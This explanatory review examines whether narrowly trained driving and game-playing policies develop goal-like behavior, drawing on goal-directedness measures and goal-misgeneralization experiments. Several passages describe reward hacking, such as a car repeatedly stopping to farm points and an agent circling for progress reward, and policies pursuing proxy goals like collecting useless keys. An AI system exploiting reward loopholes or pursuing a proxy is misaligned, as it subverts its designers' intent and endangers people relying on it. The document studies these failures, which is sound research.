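# Can Narrowly Trained Control Policies Develop Behavior That Generalizes Like Goals?

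## What is a narrowly trained control policy, and what is in dispute?

A control policy, usually written π, is a trained program that takes in an observation, such as the current camera images, and returns an action or a probability for each available action. It repeats this a fraction of a second later. Such a program might steer a driverless car, move a robot arm, or play a single video game. A narrow policy is trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. Researchers disagree about whether such training gives the network only reactions that work in the situations that produced them, or something that behaves like a goal, in that the policy keeps bringing about the same outcome in situations the training never covered.

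Much of the evidence comes from driving, where many recent policies are "end to end". *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an end-to-end system as a single network that takes camera images, navigation commands and the vehicle's own state and outputs the path the car should follow. An older design uses separate modules to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, and engineers specify by hand what each module passes to the next. In an end-to-end system, nobody writes a rule about stopping for people, so whatever the car does at a pedestrian crossing comes from its training.

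### Two ways to train a policy

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. Engineers collect N moments of expert driving, each pairing an observation oᵢ with the expert's action or path yᵢ, and adjust the network until this average is as small as they can make it:

(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ))

Here L measures the gap between what the expert did and what the policy would do. The formula has no separate term for safety or comfort, so it reflects them only to the extent that the expert drove safely and comfortably. Yang and colleagues point out that two paths can be equally far from the expert's path even if one is smooth and the other is full of hard braking.

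Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with trial and error. Designers write a reward function R, a formula that returns a number after every step: a little for progress along the route, perhaps, and a large negative number for a collision. The policy then drives, usually in a simulator, and the training software adds up the numbers for the whole drive. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write this total as

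G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ the action, and sₜ₊₁ the situation that follows. Training adjusts the network to raise the average of G over many drives. The two methods often come in sequence, with imitation producing a competent driver and reinforcement learning refining it.

### The reward during training and afterwards

After training, a reinforcement learning policy normally has no access to any reward. Its inputs are the cameras, the route and the car's own state. The training software computes the reward, a number it uses to make some actions more likely in some situations. Once engineers stop training and install the network in a car, nothing needs to compute that number. This is a reason to doubt that the policy wants reward, although textbooks often come close to saying it does.

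Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that high training scores do not show that a system is a reward optimizer, meaning here one that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. This is because training selects equally for reward and for anything that always accompanies it. If a policy earns reward exactly when it reaches a certain place, and that place holds the only red object in sight, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Turner also predicts that reward probably will not be the main thing these trained systems pursue, though he allows that some could come to seek it. In a note added in 2023, he specifies that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from the results of its own attempts and do not plan ahead using a model of the environment.

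The word "normally" allows for some exceptions. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes systems that stop training and afterwards only choose actions from continual learners, which keep learning while they act. Yang and colleagues describe driving systems in which a fixed policy proposes several paths and a separate scoring program picks one while the car is driving. The score then helps steer the car, although the network that proposed the paths need not represent the score.

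So the reward function alone cannot settle what a finished policy will do on an unfamiliar road. Somebody has to put it on one.

### Unfamiliar situations, and tests that can miss them

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy sees in training and those it encounters later. It can come from the environment, as with snow or an unfamiliar street layout, or from the policy's own errors. For example, a car that drifts slightly off the center of its lane sees the road from an angle that few demonstrations contain, makes a slightly larger error there, and may end up off the road.

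*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests the effect of a single change using pairs of routes in CARLA, a simulator used in much driving research. The routes in a pair have the same location and traffic but differ in one element, such as whether a pedestrian or an animal crosses the road. According to the paper, earlier CARLA benchmarks typically reused training scenarios at test time, so a high score could reflect memorization.

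How the test runs matters as much as what it contains. An open-loop test scores the policy's plan against a recorded drive, without letting the plan change what happens next. Suppose the human driver in the recording stops at a crossing, but the policy plans to carry on at full speed. The policy loses points for that frame, but the next frame still shows the car slowing down because the human braked. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the car, so each prediction affects what the policy observes next and how surrounding road users behave (*Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). *DriveE2E* (2025) lists efficiency and real recorded trajectories as advantages of open-loop tests, and notes that the simulated road users in closed-loop tests may behave unrealistically.

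Open-loop and closed-loop measures can disagree badly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven driving systems on distance from the recorded path, the traditional open-loop measure, and on closed-loop driving score, and found no significant relation (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). UniAD, the system that stayed closest to the recorded path, had the second-worst driving score. A newer open-loop score, which checks each plan for collisions, leaving the road and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving score across eight systems. But one cautious system came third on that score and only fifth in closed loop, which the researchers attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. These samples are small, but they are enough to show that a low distance error doesn't prove good driving.

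A closed-loop score can also depend on more than the network being tested. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that the default controller in Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark, sometimes replaced a network's own steering with steering toward the next point on the route. When they switched this off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while that of another well-known system, VAD, hardly changed. A baseline that ignored all its sensors and followed the route at a constant five meters per second scored 48.57 under the default settings. Part of UniAD's original score therefore came from the controller and isn't evidence that the network had a goal.

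### Five policies at one pedestrian crossing

Suppose engineers train a self-driving car in one town. At every crossing there, a pedestrian presses a button, an amber beacon flashes, and the pedestrian steps onto the stripes just beyond a painted stop line. The car slows, stops at the line, waits and drives on. The engineers want the pedestrian to cross unharmed and the trip to continue. Five different policies could produce this behavior.

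In a capability failure, the policy stops acting competently when conditions change. For example, when snow covers the road, a self-driving car might brake for shadows, drift toward the curb and stall. Its movements can't be explained as pursuing any outcome, intended or unintended.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not the reason the action is right. Here the cue might be the beacon. If so, the car would drive at full speed toward a person in plain view when the bulb is dead, and stop on an empty road when the beacon is stuck on. A fixed response to the beacon would explain all of this, though the otherwise smooth driving makes it easy to mistake for something more purposeful.

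Pursuit of a proxy looks different once the road changes. A proxy is an outcome that coincided with the intended one in training but may not do so later. In this town, "at rest on the painted line" could be a proxy. Suppose a pedestrian steps out fifteen meters before the line. The car swerves around the person, brakes early because the road is wet, edges past a parked van and stops exactly on the line. It may never have made that sequence of movements before, yet it ends where its training drives ended. Reaching the same outcome by different actions when the situation changes is goal-like generalization, and in this case the outcome is the wrong one. If the policy was trained by reinforcement learning with a correct reward, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) calls this goal misgeneralization. The paper describes it as potentially more dangerous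 than a capability failure, because incompetence causes accidents, whereas a competent system can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad situations.

In reward hacking, the reward function itself is flawed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. Suppose the car earns ten points each time it stops for a pedestrian and moves off without hitting anyone. With enough room, it can stop, roll forward a few centimeters, and stop again, collecting the points several times while one person crosses. Knox and colleagues illustrate the classic version, an agent that circles forever to collect reward for progress and never arrives. They also checked nine published reward functions for driving and found that seven gave a higher total to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that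 stayed safely parked. This flaw in the formulas doesn't show that any trained car learned to crash. The same review found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the learned driving, perhaps because designers had already tuned such behavior away. The obvious remedy for reward hacking is to correct the formula and retrain, but that doesn't fix goal misgeneralization, because there the formula is already correct.

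A policy that pursues the intended outcome stops for the person wherever they step out, with or without a beacon, waits longer if they are slow, and then continues the trip.

On the training streets, the beacon, the painted line and the person always appear together, so all five cars brake at the same spot and no one could tell them apart by reading a log of their drives. Reward hacking is a partial exception, because the policy has to find the loophole during training to learn it. But on a busy street, the reward-hacking car would have no room to stop twice, so its behavior would look like ordinary good driving.

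Something close to this has happened in research. An earlier CARLA benchmark allowed such slow driving that pedestrians didn't affect the result. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports that PlanT, a planner that reads a list of nearby objects instead of camera images, reached expert-level performance on this benchmark even though its inputs didn't include pedestrians.

The improved planner in that study does react to them. The researchers had a pedestrian cross in front of the car and tested speed limits of 50, 100 and 120 kilometers per hour. As the limit rose, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. The planner does not receive the car's own speed, and the researchers infer that it treats a higher limit as a sign of a faster car that needs a longer distance to brake. A car already moving slowly might therefore stop braking, or even speed up, to match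 a familiar braking pattern. The planner's decision to stop depends on the pedestrian, but its choice of where to stop depends partly on a shortcut, the speed limit. Because one network can mix cases in this way, it is safer to apply the five labels to behavior in a given situation than to whole policies.

### Three senses of "narrow"

People use "narrow" for at least three properties, and a policy can have one without the others.

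A control policy is usually called narrow because it is trained on few tasks, such as only driving or only playing one game. It can also be narrow because its training data have little variety, even when the dataset is large. The PlanT 2.0 study used about 500,000 samples, but the rule-based expert that generated them changed lanes along nearly the same path every time. When the researchers moved the car closer to an obstacle than usual, the planner could not steepen its lane change and planned a path into the obstacle. Other systems are trained for a narrow task but draw on broad background data. For example, SimLingo, one of the driving policies tested in Fail2Drive, builds on a network pretrained on images and text.

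Training environments also have to vary in the right ways. In CoinRun, a video game that Langosco and colleagues modified, software generates endless levels with different obstacles and enemies. Their training version always put the coin at the right-hand end, so the policy practiced crossing many different levels but never encountered the coin anywhere else.

In the remaining sense, a policy is narrow because it has few possible actions. Some driving policies output only steering, throttle and brake, but these are enough to take a car anywhere the roads go. A small set of actions therefore does little to limit the outcomes a policy could bring about.

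### The dispute

Some hold that a system trained for one task has no goals that could carry over to new situations. On this view, a driving network is a large collection of responses fitted to its training roads, and words like "pursue" reflect the designers' purpose or the way observers talk. In a new place, the network would break down or give the wrong trained response rather than competently seek an outcome of its own.

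Others hold that training on one task can produce such goals. Langosco and colleagues defend a version of this view. They use "goal" to mean a pattern of goal-directed behavior and make no claim about desires or experience. They say goal misgeneralization can arise only if the training environment varies enough to teach robust skills and some proxy tracks the intended outcome in training but diverges from it later. Neither condition concerns the number of tasks, and they add that the two together are not sufficient.

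Part of the disagreement is about what "goal" means. Someone who reserves the word for a network that represents an outcome internally and plans toward it can accept every observation of the car that stops on the painted line and still deny that the car has a goal. Formal tests for telling goals from habits try to make that choice of definition explicit, and the arguments about agency depend on it. But much of the dispute is about fact. In the crossing example, we could test this by putting the beacon, the line and the person in different places and seeing whether the car's behavior breaks down, follows a cue, or finds a new way to the same result.

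## How can an observer tell a goal from a habit?

Suppose the car in the crossing example stops exactly on the painted line at fifty crossings. An observer could say that it seeks the line, or that it brakes whenever white paint reaches a certain height in the camera image. Both descriptions fit all fifty stops, so anyone who prefers the first needs evidence other than those stops.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) argues that ascribing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. Later formal measures build on this idea. In what Dennett calls the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. He contrasts this with the physical stance, in which the observer predicts from a system's material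 makeup and the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which the observer expects a system to do what its makers built it to do, such as an alarm clock ringing at the time it is set for. With a chess computer, the intentional stance is often the only practical one. A player who knows nothing about the computer's code can still predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

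Crediting a system with a goal is informative only if the goal predicts behavior we didn't already know about when we chose it. Without this requirement, anything could count as having a goal. Dennett gives the example of the lectern he is speaking from. Someone could say that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and it does stay put. He rejects this explanation because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the belief and desire to fit. Saying that the car "wants to do whatever it did at those fifty crossings" fails for the same reason. Saying that it "wants to stop on the line" is useful only if this correctly predicts what the car does at the fifty-first crossing, where the line is in a new place.

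Dennett accepts the thermostat as a minimal case of a system with a goal. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter standard, the unity condition, under which a goal must unify facts that a mechanical description leaves separate. An animal's goal of getting food does this, because the animal seeks food in many ways, triggered by different sights and smells, and probably no single mechanism covers exactly those behaviors. A thermostat does not meet the condition, because one switch accounts for every time it turns on the boiler.

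### Spoiling the food

Psychologists designed an experiment in which a rat pursuing a goal would behave differently from a rat acting out of habit. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes training hungry rats to press a lever for one food while giving them a second food whether or not they pressed. One group then acquired an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group acquired an aversion to the other food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that the earned food was sucrose pellets and that the aversion came from injections that made the rats ill. When the rats could press the lever again, but received no food for it, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

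A rat that presses the lever to get food should press less once the food is unpleasant. If pressing is a habit, meaning a response that the lever triggers because pressing was rewarded in the past, the rat should press as much as before. Withholding the food kept the rats from learning during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, which would have weakened even a habit. The control group had also acquired a comparably strong aversion, so a general effect of illness can't explain the difference.

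A rat that keeps pressing is harder to interpret, because it may be working for the food without having discovered that it now dislikes it. In earlier experiments, Balleine and Dickinson found that after a single pairing of sucrose with illness, rats pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. Rescorla found an effect without a second taste, and Balleine and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how close the action is to the food. In their 2005 experiments, thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Illness alone reduced the second action, but the first declined only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again. The same rat can therefore look goal-directed in one action and habitual in another during a single session.

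This test does not carry over directly to a frozen policy, whose network no longer changes because training has ended. The rat's preferences change between training and test, and it has the new preference when it returns to the lever. A frozen policy receives no reward, so changing the reward formula to penalize stopping on the line would not change how the car drives, whether it had a goal or only habits. Policies that take an instruction as input are a partial exception, because a tester can change the instruction.

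Testers can instead move the outcome, for example by repainting the line fifteen meters further on, or block the usual route to it. A car with a habit tied to the old place should brake where it always did, while a car with the goal of stopping on the line should change its movements to end up there. As a control, testers can make an equally large change to something other than the outcome, such as the color of a nearby wall, and see whether the car ignores it.

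This version establishes less than the original. The rats stopped working for an outcome that had lost its value, but if a policy follows the line to its new place, we learn only that its actions depend on where the line is. It might keep seeking lines no matter what harm resulted, which is a concern if the policy drives a car.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation of how strongly a set of observations favors a goal. A "device" account describes a system directly as a rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" account names a goal, computes the best actions for it, and predicts that the system will usually take them. Write x for the inputs so far and y for the actions. The probability of the actions under each account is a weighted average:

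M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x), over all devices d considered

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x), over all goals u considered

Here π_u is a policy that mostly chooses the best actions for goal u and sometimes errs, and the weights w say how plausible each device or goal was beforehand. If the observer starts with even odds between the two accounts, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x))

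The researchers tested this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device chose each move based only on the kind of cell in front and the previous move, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. An agent's goal was to reach one of the four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device account made its moves more than 200 million times as probable as the agent account did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent account was favored by about 940 to 1. The agent account was also favored when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route took 36, because few simple rules would have led it through the corridors at all. The test classified wall-following as device behavior, although an onlooker might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid the walls.

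The calculation can assign a high probability to one account even when neither account predicts the behavior well. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the device account received a probability of 0.92, but treating every move as equally likely would have predicted the path slightly better than either account did.

The same approach can classify a reactive network as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. Describing it as a device means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. So the fact that a driving network only maps images to steering doesn't show that it lacks a goal. Langosco and colleagues later based a formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this comparison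 between agent and device descriptions.

An example with invented numbers shows how the evidence adds up. In a game, a policy has learned to reach a green door that was always in the top right corner. Testers build ten levels with the door elsewhere. They think the agent account, on which the policy seeks the door, is unlikely, and give it prior odds of 1 to 9. It predicts that the policy will reach the door with probability 0.9 on each level. The device account, on which the policy heads for the corner and sometimes bumps into the door, gives 0.3. The policy reaches the door on all ten levels:

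posterior odds = (1/9) × (0.9/0.3)¹⁰ = 59,049/9 = 6,561

P(agent) = 6,561/6,562 ≈ 0.9998

Two failures among the ten would lower the probability to about 0.94, since each failure is seven times as probable under the device account (0.7 against 0.1). The multiplication assumes the levels are independent tests. If they were ten near-copies of one layout, they would provide little more evidence than one level, and a single success raises the probability only from 0.10 to 0.25.

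The strength of the result depends even more on the best habit that the experimenters try to rule out. "It always goes to the corner" is easy to rule out, but a skeptic might propose a better rule: turn toward the largest patch of green and step around whatever is in the way. Suppose this rule predicts success with probability 0.8 per level. The same ten successes then raise the probability of the agent account from 0.10 to only 0.27. If the rule predicts success with probability 0.9, the levels provide no evidence and the probability stays at 0.10. To distinguish the two accounts, the experimenters would then need levels where the only path to the door begins by turning away from it.

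Orseau and colleagues describe a general form of this problem, in which the observer counts every computable rule as a possible device and gives shorter programs more weight. One of those programs computes the best actions for any given goal, so every agent can also be described as a device, with a program that is longer by a fixed amount. They consider penalizing devices for computing time as well, but the agent account has no such penalty for computing the best actions, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They suggest lowering the prior weight of goals to compensate. The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another, the device was a better explanation than any agent with a single fixed goal, but a worse one than an agent that could change goals.

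### Scores for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

Their main example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Let the goal U be worth +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Since a real mouse may pursue cheese clumsily, the observer considers every level of success that is possible, and for each level builds a model mouse that achieves it while behaving as randomly as possible otherwise. That is the "maximum entropy" part. For a single choice, the model mouse picks action d in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | d, s]). When β is zero the model mouse flips a coin, and when β is large it nearly always goes for the cheese.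 The score uses the β that best predicts the real mouse:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ (log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n))]

Here π_β is the model, n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over all decisions, and E_π is an average over what the real policy does. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model also does so 80 percent of the time, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β may be negative. The score is zero if the mouse's actions cannot affect whether it gets the cheese.

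If the observer doesn't know the goal, the score is the highest that any goal in a chosen set receives. MacDermott and colleagues measured scores for both known and unknown goals in CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid where wind pushes the player toward a cliff. As they made policies more random, both scores fell toward zero. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the actual reward fell, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming for it. The score for an unknown goal stayed high, because the policies went to the nearest target squares, and this behavior fit a narrower goal better than the one the reward specified.

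The MEG score depends heavily on the choice of variables. With a rich enough set of goals, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions, which is the same problem as with the lectern. If the policy pursues something that nobody thought to measure, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that MEG describes behavior only in the situations where it was measured, so on the training streets it would give the painted line and the person equal scores as the car's goal. The researchers suggest that experimental changes might separate true goals from ones that correlate with them, but leave that to future work.

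Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that doesn't require anyone to name a goal. They compare two ways of producing a policy by chance. One picks an action at random for every state. The other draws a random reward function and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is the ratio

G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random reward) / P(π₀ | random actions)

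A policy that does well under many reward functions gets a high G. Nobody can check every possible reward function, so the researchers generate equal numbers of policies that come from reward functions and policies that don't, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives π₀ a probability p of having come from a reward function, then G = p/(1 − p). For example, p = 0.8 gives G = 4. In another version, they compare ordinary random rewards with sparse ones, which are near zero almost everywhere, because a policy that does well with sparse rewards should have to look further ahead.

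They tested the idea in thousands of artificial environments with ten states each, in a simple taxi game, and on the language model LLaMA-2-7B. In the ten-state environments, policies looked more goal-directed if they avoided staying put and passed through states with many exits. The taxi results were inconclusive. When the researchers altered 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers rated it about as goal-directed as before. With LLaMA, they fine-tuned some copies on every token (a word or piece of a word) of the training text and others on only one or ten random tokens per sequence. A classifier could use the networks' internal activity to tell these copies apart, even on a second dataset. This shows that it could detect how a network had been trained, but not necessarily that it detected goal-directedness. Even with a reliable G, we could not tell whether the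 car seeks the line or protects the pedestrian.

Under any of these measures, a system that lacks a skill can look like one that lacks a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its skills would allow:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

Each R is an average score on the task. For example, if the model scores 6, random actions score 2 and full use of the model's skills would score 10, GD is 0.5. The researchers estimated the score for full use by testing each skill separately. Most of the language models they tested in spring 2025 were reasonably good at estimating a block's height when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower. Control policies also need separate skill tests. If a robot arm misses a cup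 that testers have moved, they need to know whether it could have grasped a cup in that spot.

### Is any such measure objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that any goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and shouldn't count as the discovery of a property that the system has by itself.

Their most persuasive argument is that adding a condition to any definition of a goal gives a different goal that may fit the behavior equally well. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, any food or relief from hunger, and it may want it now or later. Similarly, the car on the line could be seeking stop lines, white stripes or places where cars usually stop. They also object that MEG models a single decision maker. When two mice compete for cheese or several cars meet at a busy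 junction, each must account for what others will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the network doesn't remove the difficulty, because different internal arrangements can produce the same goal-directed behavior. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and used classifiers to predict each network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about control policies, because the networks sorted data points and took no actions. Also, failing to find a common code in the weights of many separate networks doesn't show that nobody can find where one particular network represents an outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the limits of their classifiers could explain the failure.

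Their argument counts against a single score that is the same for every observer, but the people who devised the measures mostly don't claim to have one. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. The argument has less force against a comparison between two stated hypotheses. If one predicts that the car will stop at the line and the other that it will stop at the person, fifteen meters away, where it stops is not a matter of interpretation. Dennett argues more generally that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but the facts about whether it succeeds are "perfectly objective". Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. Their own proposal, to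 watch how behavior unfolds in simulations under varying constraints, is similar to moving the line.

Such comparisons can rule out some explanations of a policy's behavior, but they never leave exactly one. If the car follows the line to a new place, it isn't simply braking at the old spot, but it could still be seeking any white stripe until someone tests that by painting a different stripe nearby. Careful researchers therefore report that a policy pursued one specific thing rather than another specific thing in certain tests.

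### Four checks on an experiment

Testers can block the usual route, or change how the vehicle or arm responds, and see whether the policy reaches the same result through different movements. This is a practical test of the unity condition. The new route must be one the policy didn't practice in training, because a policy that practiced thousands of detours may have a habit of making detours. In a related test of persistence, Everitt and colleagues had language models build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed partway through, and recorded whether the models tried again.

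Testers can move the outcome, leave the rest of the scene unchanged, and see whether the policy follows it. Going to the old location and pursuing the outcome then require different actions. Testers should confirm that the policy can reach the new location. Otherwise, a failure could mean that the policy had no goal, had a different goal, or lacked the skill.

One test is whether the policy ignores changes that shouldn't matter, but an observer needs to try more than one kind of change. A system can reliably head for the right place and still be drawn to something that merely resembles a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids written out as text. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference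 to its performance. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went toward the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the useless key about two-thirds of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

An observer can also check whether the policy uses an internal representation of the outcome, which requires more than finding one. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the language model's internal activity, and it placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. About 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid, as were 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map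 rather than a failure to aim for the goal. But when the researchers replaced parts of that activity to shift the represented position of the goal or the player, the moves changed only if they intervened in all layers at once and at particular points in the text. Information that researchers can read out of a network may therefore have little effect on what the network does. Dennett likewise holds that an internal state counts as a representation only because of its role in regulating behavior. He also distinguishes the pattern in behavior from any matching pattern inside the system, and notes that doubts about the internal pattern are no reason to doubt the behavioral one. A policy can reach an outcome by new routes and follow it to new places even if nobody knows how the network represents it. Even a representation that does steer the policy's actions is not enough to show planning, which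 has separate criteria.

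## Do game-playing agents pursue a proxy when it separates from the reward?

Games make it easy to test whether a policy still pursues the reward when the reward moves. Software generates the levels, so researchers can change one rule and get thousands of levels with the reward in a new place. Langosco and colleagues did this in 2022 and describe their results as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization.

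They start from a formal definition. Suppose a policy trained on a reward R goes on to play changed levels. It undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little of R there and if, on average over the paths τ that it takes,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The two sides of the inequality are the probabilities of a path under the agent and device accounts that Orseau and colleagues proposed. The reward R′ that the policy appears to optimize is its "behavioral objective". A policy that reaches the intended outcome everywhere also satisfies the inequality, so only low reward distinguishes a failure, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the researchers don't formally define "low". The missing definition hardly matters for a policy that runs straight past a coin, but it matters more for one that gathers useless keys while still opening most of the chests.

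Langosco and colleagues computed the two probabilities in a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had generated themselves. The probability of agent behavior was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's former location and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the evidence about the trained game players comes from their observed behavior.

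Those agents learned arcade-style games from a suite called Procgen. Each policy received the pixels of the current frame and had no memory of earlier ones. The researchers trained each one by reinforcement learning on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the level. The researchers trained a policy on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested it with the coin at random reachable places. The policy still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end.

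The trained policy would sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the researchers also estimated how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would collect it. The trained policy missed the coin less often than such a policy would, so the coin had some influence on its behavior, even though it had never needed to look for one.

"It moves right" and "it moves to the wall" both describe this behavior. To distinguish between the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The policy reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

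The critic learned a different proxy from the actor, even though the two share most of their network and trained on the same rewards. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the training algorithm, the actor chooses the actions and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. PPO uses this estimate to determine whether an action turned out better than expected. On 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In the runs with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor kept going. Inferring what the policy pursues from the critic would therefore give the wrong answer.

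CoinRun is good evidence that an agent can stay competent when the reward moves, but weak evidence that its policy brings about an outcome by whatever means the level requires. The agent still dodges obstacles skillfully in the changed levels, so missing the coins is not a capability failure. But a simple rule, "go right, and jump over or dodge whatever is in the way", explains both the missed coins and the walk through the wall. A policy that sought the end of the level as a place would have had some reason to stop there. A better test would be a level where the agent has to double back to the left before reaching the end, but the researchers didn't report one.

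The researchers also trained policies with the coin's position randomized in some of the levels. Randomizing it in just 2 percent of them, or 2,000 of 100,000, made the policies go for the coin far more reliably in the test, and a larger share helped further. Variety in obstacles and enemies alone had not produced this improvement.

### Mazes, keys and chests

A maze gives stronger evidence, because a rule like "go up and right" gets stuck at the first dead end. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to steer a mouse to cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Different mazes require different turns, sometimes away from the corner, so the policy reached the same outcome through many different sequences of moves. Moving the cheese showed that this outcome was reaching the corner rather than the cheese. The policy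 therefore passes two of the practical checks for a goal, though the experiment doesn't show how the network picks its turns.

Policies also learned to head for the corner when this was an imperfect way to find cheese during training. The researchers trained further policies with the cheese placed at random inside a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. They were somewhat surprised that policies kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

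In the keys-and-chests game, the policy earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always scarce. In test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the policy made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless and collecting them took time. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

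The game displays the keys a player already holds in a corner of the screen, and the policy occasionally spent the rest of a level trying to reach them, even though they cannot be collected. So pictures of keys could trigger whatever the network had learned. The policy's routes to real keys still look like pursuit, but the target seems closer to "key-shaped images" than to a stock of keys.

Langosco and colleagues give two preconditions for an agent to pursue a proxy, which are varied training and a proxy that later stops matching the reward. Without the variety, a policy tends to memorize action sequences that fail in new levels. Both preconditions are easy to meet, because almost any real task needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Whether the agent learns a proxy or the reward therefore depends mostly on what is easiest for the network and the algorithm to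 learn. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended outcome if the proxy uses simpler features or is denser, meaning that it comes up more often. In the keys game, the proxy was denser. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced creatures that mostly care about things like food and love.

### Was it really the color?

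The fourth experiment tested whether a policy would follow color or shape. The researchers trained it to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases, not counting those where it had to cross the red line on the way. They concluded that the policy had generalized by color rather than by shape.

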